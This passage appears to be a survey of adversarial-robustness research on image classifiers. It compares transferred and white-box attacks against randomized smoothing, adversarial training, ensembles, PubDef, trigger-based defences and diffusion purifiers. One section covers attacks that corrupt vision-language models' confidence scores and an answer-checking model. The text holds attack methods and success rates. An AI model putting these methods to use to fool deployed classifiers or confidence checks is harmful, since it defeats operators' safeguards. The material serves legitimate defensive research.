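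The benchmark also omits the noise level σ, which affects both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers mislabelled or abstained on 33% of unaltered pictures with σ = 0.25 and 56% with σ = 1. The benchmark's smoothed model did better than either, even under I-FGSM attack. The benchmark's pictures are therefore probably easier than the average ImageNet picture, and its σ is unlikely to be as high as 1. *AdvAD* (2025) tests smoothing at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but these tests give the attacker partial access to the defended model, so they do not measure pure transfer.

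### Which perturbations survive the noise?

An attack's success against ordinary networks poorly predicts its success against smoothed models. P2FA fooled VGG-16 far more often than PI-FGSM did, but PI-FGSM caused more errors in the smoothed model. The same happened with two older attacks, DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image when computing gradients, and TIM, which blurs the gradients. DIM beat TIM on all eight ordinary networks, but the smoothed model made more errors under TIM (32.5%) than under DIM (28.8%).

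PI-FGSM and TIM both spread the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, which probably helps it survive the noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise at each pixel is about four times as large as a change of 16/255. But a classifier can combine information from many pixels, and averaging over a block of 16 × 16 pixels makes the noise 16 times smaller. A perturbation with the same sign throughout the block keeps its full size, which is about four times the remaining noise, while one whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel averages to zero.

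OPS may succeed for a related reason. Smoothing takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the picture, and OPS looks for a perturbation that works on many randomly altered copies. GRA and PGN, two other attacks that use gradients from points around the current picture, also raised the smoothed model's error rate above 40%. The benchmark does not test this explanation directly, and the attacks also differ in many other ways.

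DRA's result is harder to interpret because its surrogate is a retrained ResNet-50. Retraining changes the surrogate's gradients and may bring them closer to those of the smoothed model. An attacker can retrain a surrogate without any access to the target, so this still counts as a transferred attack. But the result does not show how often attacks created on an ordinary surrogate would succeed.

Newer attacks deliberately produce coarse patterns. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters the compressed representation that an image generator uses, rather than changing pixels directly, then decodes it into a picture. The resulting perturbations are mostly smooth. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack fooled ViT 71.3% of the time, 21.8 percentage points more than the best earlier attack in the comparison.

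This attack also has a looser budget. Its nominal limit is 16/255, but Shaar and colleagues penalise larger changes rather than forbid them. The penalty is ten times the average excess over all colour values. If 1% of the values exceed the limit by another 16/255, the penalty is only about 0.006, tiny compared with the loss from a confident mistake. Even a model with an L∞ certificate at 16/255 would have no guarantee against such a picture, because the perturbation can exceed the certified radius.

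### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the specific wrong label the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues gave these attacks 300 steps instead of ten. Mistakes the model would make without an attack hardly affect the results, since they rarely match the attacker's label.

| Targeted attack | VGG-16 | Visformer | Adversarially trained | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
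| L2T | 80.5% | 93.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| M3D | 89.2% | 76.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| OPS | 19.7% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 36.3% |

L2T, which learns combinations of picture transformations, almost always made Visformer, an undefended transformer, output the chosen label, but it never succeeded against the smoothed model. OPS succeeded against the smoothed model on 363 pictures in 1,000, while no other targeted attack succeeded on more than four. OPS was more successful against the smoothed model than against any undefended network except the surrogate. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks have limited effect on defences. This holds for the smoothed and adversarially trained models under every targeted attack they tested except OPS, but not for HGD, a defence that cleans each picture with a trained denoiser. L2T succeeded against HGD 86.8% of the time.

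A smoothed model may abstain when the vote is close, and it is unclear from the benchmark whether abstentions count as errors. If they do, some of the untargeted "successes" may be refusals to answer. But a targeted success requires the model to return the attacker's label, so abstentions can't explain the 36.3% for OPS. The order of the two defences also changes here, with the adversarially trained model fooled more often than the smoothed one.

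### Other tests of smoothed classifiers

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, tested an attack that divides an image into blocks, rescales each block and rotates some of them while computing gradients. At a budget of 16/255, it succeeded against a smoothed model 28.7% or 29.5% of the time, depending on the surrogate. They state that the models correctly classified all 1,000 images before the attack. If this includes the smoothed model, the attack caused all of these errors.

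Liu and colleagues followed earlier work that uses the same public collection of attacks and pictures as Wang and colleagues. In that benchmark, a similar attack called BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks, gave the smoothed model an error rate of 33.2%, but the model would probably have made most of those errors without an attack. The pictures may have been selected only because the undefended networks classified them correctly. If so, the new attack had little effect on the smoothed model.

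A smoothed system can also look safe because the attacker ignored the noise. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examines attacks on the confidence scores of models that answer questions about pictures. Under a transferred attack, smoothing seemed to work, and the confidence score became useful again. The researchers then attacked the smoothed system directly by averaging over its random noise. In every case they tested, this attack moved the score beyond the limit their certificate required. They did not run it on all four models, so the result may not generalize.

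### A test where certificates cover the attack

On a 224 × 224 image, an L2 certificate has to be very large to cover even a modest L∞ budget. The problem is much smaller for data with few input features. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) applied smoothing to language models that classify records of network connections as normal or as a type of intrusion. The noise affects only the features that an intruder can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes, of which CIC-IDS-2018 has 14 and HIKARI-2021 has 25.

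With 14 features, an L2 radius of 0.19 covers every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.05. With 25 features, the radius must be 0.25. Li used σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, which allow certificates up to a radius of about 0.46, so many records had certificates large enough to cover the attack. The attacks came from a surrogate built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| L∞ budget of 0.05 | CIC-IDS-2018 | HIKARI-2021 |
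|---|---|---|
| Smoothed accuracy without an attack | 79% | 88% |
| Correct and certified for the whole budget | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Still correct under the attack, among records correct before it | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Still correct under the attack, among all records (estimated) | 72% | 87% |

The last row is the product of the first and third rows, which puts the attack results and the certificates on the same scale. Li compares the third row with certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05, but warns that the two figures have different norms and denominators. After correction for both differences, accuracy under the attack is still 17 to 22 points above the guaranteed minimum.

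Tripling the L∞ budget to 0.15 raises the necessary L2 radii to 0.56 and 0.75. Both exceed the largest radius that 200 copies can certify, so no record had a certificate covering the whole budget. Even without that guarantee, the attack's success rate against the smoothed model stayed at 8.6% on CIC-IDS-2018 and fell from 1.6% to zero on HIKARI-2021.

However, this was a fairly weak test. On HIKARI-2021, the attack fooled the same model without smoothing on fewer than 5% of the records the model had classified correctly. A surrogate made of decision trees may have too little in common with a language model for attacks to transfer well, and a more similar surrogate could produce very different results.

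### Lipschitz and interval-trained models

Attack researchers often use smoothing as their example of a certified defence, even when their attacks have an L∞ budget. For example, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls smoothing "a major advance in certified defenses" but defines its attack in L∞. Networks trained with interval bounds have L∞ certificates, so they would be a more natural test of whether a guarantee helps at such budgets.

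Published figures give a likely range for a certified model's accuracy under transferred attacks. Certified accuracy is the guaranteed minimum, and clean accuracy is a practical maximum because attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under a transferred attack should therefore lie between 35.8% and 53.7%.

That maximum is low. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues built in 2017 kept 64% accuracy under transferred attacks at the same budget, which AD-CERT could not be expected to match even if the attacks had no effect on it. AD-CERT's guarantee becomes an advantage only if an attack reduces the adversarially trained network's accuracy below 35.8%. That would take a much stronger attack than the ones researchers usually transfer, since the newer adversarially trained network that served as AD-CERT's teacher kept 42.0%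 accuracy even under the white-box attacks in AutoAttack.

The same reasoning can be used to compare two certified models without running any attack. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 64% at an L2 radius of 1. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt network for that radius labels only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. The smoothed classifier should therefore be more accurate under any transferred attack within that radius, if it uses enough noisy copies to avoid abstaining. Its 64% comes from only 100 pictures, but the 23-point difference is well beyond the margin of error. For an L∞ budget of 16/255, neither model has a useful guaranteed minimum accuracy, so only a test could show which does better.

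## Can a model pass one robustness test and fail the other?

A model can pass either test and fail the other. Some models withstand white-box attacks only because their gradients are misleading, and adversarial examples computed on another model still fool them. Training on transferred attacks makes other models resistant to such attacks, but a white-box attacker can still fool them on nearly every image. A valid certificate rules out both failures, but only for perturbations within its radius.

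### How gradient masking works

Gradient-based attacks assume that the slope of the loss at the input shows where the loss is high farther away. Gradient masking makes this assumption false. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a single input, which the attacker can move by any amount t between −1 and 1. The classifier makes a mistake when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss follows straight lines between these points:

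| Move t | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

At t = 0 the loss rises to the left, so the fast gradient sign method jumps to −1, where the loss is lower than at the start. PGD climbs in small steps to the small peak at −0.1 and gets stuck there with a loss of 0.3. Both attacks fail, so the model looks robust over the whole interval, although every t above 0.38 fools it. A surrogate without the small peak has a loss that rises to the right. Its adversarial example is t = 1, where the target's loss is 2.0.

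A white-box attacker can get past the bump by starting PGD from a random point. In this example, 45% of starting points lie to the right of the dip, and PGD climbs from any of them to t = 1. With five random starts, at least one succeeds about 95% of the time.

### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can produce such bumps by itself. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had trained on ImageNet with one-step adversarial examples, which take much less computation than PGD examples. The earlier researchers had concluded that the network would resist transferred attacks, because it resisted one-step white-box attacks and iterative attacks seldom transferred between models. The table gives error rates at an L∞ budget of 16/256.

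| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| White-box, one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| White-box, two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| White-box, a random step and then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The one-step white-box attack raised the trained network's error by less than five points, while the transferred attack raised it by 14. The attacks in the last two rows both take two steps. Replacing the first gradient step with a random one made the attack stronger, which shows how misleading the gradient at the original picture was.

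The training objective explains this result, because it rewards low loss on the examples that the one-step attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by developing a loss surface that curves near each picture so that the attack produces weak examples. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of the curved surface. On the undefended network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss was not flat. Examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other models. They gave the undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended Inception v3.

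*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on one-step examples. To fix it, Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, since the network in training can't weaken those. For an Inception ResNet v2 network, this reduced the error under the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, with a clean error of 20.2%. The method therefore improved resistance to transferred attacks, but white-box attacks with several steps or a random start still worked about as well as before.

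### Defences that broke under better attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine uncertified defences with white-box claims at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the defences' designers had chosen.

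| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

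Athalye and colleagues had to work around three kinds of bad gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They ran the network normally to compute its output but replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. For defences that alter the picture at random, one gradient reflects only one random draw, so they averaged gradients over many draws. Defences like PixelDefend clean the picture through a long chain of computations in which the gradient can vanish or explode. For these, they computed the gradient at the cleaned picture and used it as if the cleaning step had changed nothing.

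Thermometer encoding also shows that a transferred attack can reveal a weakness but understate it. The model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its original evaluation, but only 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model. An improved white-box attack lowered accuracy to 30%, so the transferred attack had produced only about a quarter of the drop from 80%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

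### Diagnosing a weak white-box attack

If a transferred attack fools a model more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples, since a white-box attacker can also use transferred examples. This comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same norm, budget and test images. The white-box attack also missed an adversarial example on any single image where it failed and the transferred attack succeeded, even if the white-box attack did better on average.

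A transferred attack normally does worse than the white-box attack, but this does not show that the white-box attack is strong. The transferred attack may do worse because the surrogate resembles the target too little. In the one-dimensional example, a transferred attack would also have failed if the surrogate had happened to point left.

Athalye and colleagues list four more warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
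- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. (In the one-dimensional example, 31% of random moves fool the model.)
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.

They warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a model without these signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs are not a conclusive test.

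A model can also have both masking and real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy combined with fair accuracy under black-box attacks as a mixture of the two. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training is an example, because its 30% accuracy is far below the original claim but far above zero.

Gradient masking makes adversarial examples hard for attackers to find, whereas a valid certificate proves that none exist within the certified radius. In the one-dimensional example, no sound verifier could certify a radius above 0.38, however badly the gradient-based attacks performed. But certified models can still mask gradients beyond their certified radii and on images that cannot be certified.

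### Ensembles of dissimilar models

Defences designed against transferred attacks often resist them without having certified robustness. One approach combines several networks trained to have different weaknesses, so that an example that fools one is unlikely to fool the rest. This doesn't require any of the networks to be robust on its own.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for ensembles of three, five or eight small networks on CIFAR-10. The method takes two training pictures, say a dog and a ship, and perturbs the ship slightly until a hidden layer of network A produces nearly the same output as it does for the dog. The other networks then train on the perturbed picture with the label "ship", so they learn to ignore the features that misled A. The procedure repeats with each network in A's role. Unlike adversarial training, this lets a network keep using non-robust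 features as long as the other networks use different ones, so clean accuracy falls less.

In an ensemble of three networks, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, compared with 60–70% for an earlier method called ADP. But an attacker with access to the whole ensemble can look for a perturbation that makes its combined output wrong, and Yang and colleagues concede that robustness to white-box attacks and to large transferred perturbations remains "quite low". They say this is expected because the method spreads the weaknesses out without removing them.

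*TRS*, whose bounds on transfer motivate its design, trains the networks for perpendicular gradients and smooth losses. Its training penalty for two networks with losses L₁ and L₂ is

a·|cos(∇L₁, ∇L₂)| + b·max(‖∇L₁‖₂ + ‖∇L₂‖₂).

The maximum is taken over an L∞ ball around each training picture, and a and b set the weight of each part. The first part uses an absolute value because minimising the cosine itself would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the networks' predictions contradict each other. The CIFAR-10 test made 18 transferred attempts on each picture and counted the ensemble as fooled if any succeeded. With an attack budget of 0.06, the TRS ensemble's accuracy was above 25%, while every rival ensemble's was below 6%. White-box PGD, with only a third of that budget, reduced the TRS ensemble's accuracy to 15.1% and DVERGE's to 10.5%.

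Adding adversarial training to DVERGE helps against white-box attacks. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination had higher clean accuracy and did better against transferred attacks, but it did worse against white-box attacks with large perturbations. Yang and colleagues suggest that this tradeoff arises because an ensemble has limited capacity, so learning varied non-robust features leaves less room for robust ones.

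### PubDef

*PubDef* describes a defence of the same name that openly gives up white-box robustness. The researchers argue that the white-box setting gives attackers unrealistic powers and that defending against it lowers clean accuracy too much. They assume an attacker who can download every public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but can't train or fine-tune a network. The attacker can submit adversarial pictures but can't refine them through many queries. The model's owner keeps the weights and training data secret and relies on other security measures, such as monitoring, to stop query-based attacks.

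Such an attacker has a finite list of options, each a pair of one public model and one attack algorithm. The researchers treated this as a game and first considered a defender with four models, each trained against PGD examples from a different public model. If both sides choose their best random mixture of options, the defender's average accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained on all four kinds of example was at least 90.4% accurate against each.

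They therefore train one model on ordinary pictures and on PGD examples from a few public models. They sort public models into four groups by method: normal training, adversarial training in L∞, adversarial training in L2, and training for resistance to corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10, PubDef uses one model from each group. For CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, it uses three models, because public L2-trained models are hard to find. The examples do not depend on the model in training, so the researchers compute them once in advance. With 50 passes through the data, training takes about half as long as adversarial training.

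The evaluation combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to produce 264 transferred attacks. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against the most damaging one.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
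| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef was almost 20 percentage points more accurate under attack than the best adversarially trained model, and nearly as accurate as the undefended model on clean images. Without adversarial training, DVERGE kept 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TRS kept 30.1%. DVERGE is reportedly hard to train on other datasets.

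These figures somewhat overstate robustness, because they assume the attacker uses only one of the 264 attacks for the whole test set. An attacker who could try several on each picture would probably do better. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a picture as correct only if it survives every attack, and the DVERGE evaluation did this with 30 versions of each picture.

White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under an attack in the same ball, so no sound verifier could certify any correctly classified image at that budget. An attack that made 1,000 queries per image also reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each query raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%. But the noise also raised an undefended model's accuracy from 0.2% to 66.2%,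 so most of PubDef's improvement probably came from the noise disrupting the attack's search.

### Why so few training attacks suffice

PubDef's training covered four of the 264 attacks on CIFAR-10, yet the most damaging unseen attack lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the most damaging seen one. This difference was 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Training on all 24 public models improved accuracy under attack by only about one point.

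The researchers suggest that transferred perturbations occupy a low-dimensional part of the norm ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, but 264 perturbations can span at most 264 dimensions. If the perturbations also cluster together, a model can learn to resist them from a few examples and remain vulnerable in the rest of the ball, where a white-box attacker can search.

The evidence for clustering is mixed. Perturbations from different L∞-trained models had an average cosine of 0.23, and those from L2-trained models 0.24. In the three pictures the researchers examined, about 15 dimensions explained 90% of the variation within each of these groups, but this was out of at most 44 dimensions, because each group supplied only 44 attacks per picture. Perturbations from normally trained models had an average cosine of 0.04, and the researchers acknowledge that clustering does not explain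 why PubDef generalises among these models.

The choice of surrogate models used to train PubDef matters more than their number. Leaving out the L2-trained model reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption-trained one reduced it to 56.9%. In both cases the most damaging attack came from the missing group. PubDef's resistance therefore depends on training against the right kinds of surrogate, and it could be weaker against attacks from a new kind of public model.

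The PubDef paper also lists several limits. The defence is unsuitable for software that users install on their own devices, because an attacker can extract the weights. It covers only L∞ perturbations. A well-funded attacker could also collect data, train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence. PubDef's own training method is an obvious choice for such a surrogate, since the method and the models it trains against are public.

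### Trigger activation

A more recent defence builds in a weakness that surrogates do not share. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, train a network f to guess at random on ordinary pictures and to classify them correctly after the addition of a fixed pattern τ, the trigger. The deployed model F adds the trigger itself:

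F(x) = f(x + τ).

For every picture, the loss of F rises steeply in the direction −τ, because the network can only guess without the trigger. Nothing steers a surrogate's perturbations towards this direction, so Yu and colleagues expect them to be poorly aligned with it. They assume that the loss changes linearly between x and x + τ and derive an upper bound on the loss that a transferred attack can cause. In their experiments, larger triggers made the model more resistant to transferred attacks but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate if the trigger is too large, so they also propose learning the trigger together with the network, without a strict L∞ limit on its size.

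The same design guarantees a white-box weakness. An attacker who knows the trigger τ can submit x − τ, and the deployed model then computes f(x), which is a random guess, so accuracy falls to about 10% with ten classes. If no entry of τ exceeds the attacker's budget, this perturbation lies inside the norm ball, so about nine in ten pictures cannot have a valid certificate at that budget. The gradient points a white-box attacker in a useful direction, so this is not gradient masking. The defence works only while attackers have neither the weights nor the trigger.

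### Smoothing a confidence score

A transferred attack can also make an existing defence look better than it is. This happened with the smoothed confidence scores in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, an August 2026 study of models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker tries to lower the model's confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones, and may change each colour value by up to 8/255 but must not change the answer.

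The researchers measure the damage with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones. For the model LLaVA on the question set GQA, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.851 to 0.143. The table gives AUROC after smoothing, both under the transferred attack and under an attack aimed at the smoothed score.

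| Model and question set | Noise level σ | No attack | Transferred attack | Aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

At the higher noise level, the transferred attack lowered the score by at most 0.034, so smoothing looked like an almost complete defence. But the aimed attack lowered the score to nearly the same level as without smoothing.

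A separate model that checks the answers showed a similar pattern. Across nine pairs of models, the checker's average AUROC was 0.688 without an attack and 0.589 on adversarial images computed against the answering model. When the attacker also had the checker's gradients, the average AUROC fell to 0.223.

Attacks transferred poorly between models in this setting, even without a defence. Images made to attack one model's token-probability score lowered that model's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but lowered another model's by at most 0.05. An undefended model would therefore pass this transfer test, so passing it would be no evidence that a defence works.

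## Do defended models share weaknesses?

Most tests of a defence against transferred attacks use undefended surrogates. These tests make a defended model look safer than it is if the model is vulnerable to attacks crafted on other defended models. This vulnerability is plausible because adversarial training penalises the features that Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust, which an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget used in training. Fewer useful features remain, so two adversarially trained models are more likely to rely on the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one model should also work on the other. But the remaining features are harder to reverse, so an attacker may need a larger budget to fool either model.

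### Slightly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed attacks on ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. Each attack could change colour values by up to 16/255 and was designed to produce one particular wrong label. The table shows how often undefended targets returned that label over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP is a network that matches pictures to text descriptions.

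| Surrogate's L2 training budget | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, a training budget of 0.1 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a step in an 8-bit file. Yet training the surrogate with this budget made the attack on ViT more than eight times as successful. At training budgets above 1, success against undefended targets fell further. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate did not transfer to adversarially trained targets, but success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

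To test whether shared features were responsible, Springer and colleagues perturbed one picture until the surrogate's last hidden layer represented it much like an unrelated picture. They then measured how similar the two pictures' representations were in the target's last hidden layer, averaging over 9,900 pairs. For ViT, the cosine similarity was 0.07 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.21 with a surrogate trained with a budget of 0.5 and 0.09 with one trained with a budget of 5. Similarity rose and fell in the same way for most other targets. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares some with all of them. A very robust network probably lacks many of the features that ordinary targets use.

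Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall without relying on shared features. At a training picture where the loss is already at a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the most that a perturbation of L2 length ε can raise the loss is about

½κε²,

where κ is the greatest curvature of the loss at that picture. Adversarial training keeps this rise small and therefore reduces κ. The surrogate's gradient then changes less from place to place, and the attack is less likely to end on a small peak that the target lacks. But adversarial training also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. At small training budgets, curvature falls quickly and gradient similarity falls slowly, so attacks transfer better. At larger budgets, curvature has little left to fall, while similarity keeps declining.

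A slightly robust surrogate can produce better attacks even though its gradients match the target's less well, which complicates the shared-features account. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, attacks from an ordinary surrogate fooled an undefended ResNet-50 54.3% of the time, and attacks from an adversarially trained one did so 59.0% of the time. The best surrogate reached 83.1% without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained it to keep its loss low under small changes to its parameters and penalized how strongly its scores react to the input.

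Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the shared-features account for defended models. The gradients of adversarially trained networks aligned well with one another and with those of networks trained with a penalty on sensitivity to the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients align because all these training methods penalise the same thing. So smoothness may explain why attacks made on slightly robust surrogates work against ordinary targets, while shared features may explain why attacks made on robust surrogates work against robust targets.

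### Do large budgets exaggerate transfer?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present the strongest version of the hypothesis in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses: One Breach Exposes the Family*. They worry that an attacker could use a public defended model to break private ones of the same kind, and that switching randomly between several defences would not help.

They argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, can't measure this properly. A change that large is often visible and may damage a picture enough to confuse many models, even if they share no adversarial directions. Their main test therefore uses a budget of 4/255. The attacker has one surrogate and can't query the target. The test uses 500 pictures that all the models label correctly before the attack. They also run targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage to a picture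 rarely produces one particular wrong label.

Measured transfer rates depend heavily on the protocol. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, plain PGD examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended networks an average of 6.2% of the time. The same attack crafted on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time. OPS, which did very well in the February 2026 benchmark, succeeded 71.9% of the time from the ordinary ResNet-50 when untargeted at 16/255, but only 14.3% when the budget was 4/255 and 11.7% when the attack was targeted at 16/255.

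These results show that untargeted success at 16/255 depends heavily on the surrogate, but they don't show that distortion causes it. Both PGD attacks had the same budget, so the size of the change cannot explain the 72-point difference, and its pattern must matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues find that robust classifiers are most sensitive in the parts of a picture that show the object, so an attack on one may damage visible features that every good classifier uses. That could be called either distortion or a shared weakness. A targeted attack from the robust Swin-B would have helped to distinguish the two, but their targeted tests on classifiers used only the ordinary ResNet-50. Springer and colleagues ran targeted attacks from robust surrogates at 16/255, and the high success rates suggest that much of the transfer at this budget is not just general damage.

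A small perturbation budget also biases this test towards showing more transfer between pairs of models that are easy to fool. An attack that fails on its surrogate is unlikely to fool another model, and at 4/255, white-box PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 32.2% of images, compared with 100% for the ordinary one.

### Robust classifiers

The main test used four adversarially trained classifiers: ResNet-50, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network). At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred between them 5.8% of the time on average, and no pair exceeded 13.6%. Attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, or on two pictures in 500. Evidently, sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee transfer, and a defended surrogate works better than an ordinary one against a defended target, although its attacks still rarely transfer.

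Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide each transfer rate by the target's white-box error rate, to allow for targets that are hard to fool by any means. The result averages about 18% among the robust classifiers, but is 5.6% when the robust ResNet-50 attacks the ordinary one. By this measure, robust models share more of their weaknesses with each other than with the ordinary one. The absolute rates, which measure how many pictures are at risk, hardly differ. Attacks from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of pictures and the other three robust classifiers on an average of 4.5%.

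The researchers looked for the cause by comparing what they call the classifiers' adversarial sensitivity maps. Each map labels a colour value +1 if the loss gradient there is above 0.00001, −1 if it is below −0.00001, and 0 otherwise. The cosine between two maps shows whether the models are sensitive in the same places and directions. It was near zero between ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones, but positive for every pair of robust classifiers. This cosine is a coarser measure of gradient alignment, which predicts transfer in general. The results confirm that adversarial training makes gradients more alike, even across architectures.

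### Purifiers

A purifier alters each picture to try to remove any perturbation before an ordinary classifier labels it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers: two simple filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based methods, including DiffPure. Their attack runs PGD through a surrogate purifier and the classifier, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each PGD step. The surrogate is DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the complete system mislabelled at a budget of 4/255.

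| Target | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack through DDIM | Attack through the mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0 | 87.6 | 51.4 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 (white-box) |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
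| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The attack through DDIM succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, or 79.5% excluding the system without a purifier. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was between 87.0% and 97.8% with the purifiers, so ordinary errors could explain only a small part of the attack's success. General damage to the pictures can't explain it either, because a targeted version of the attack at 16/255 made the systems return the attacker's chosen label 82.3% of the time.

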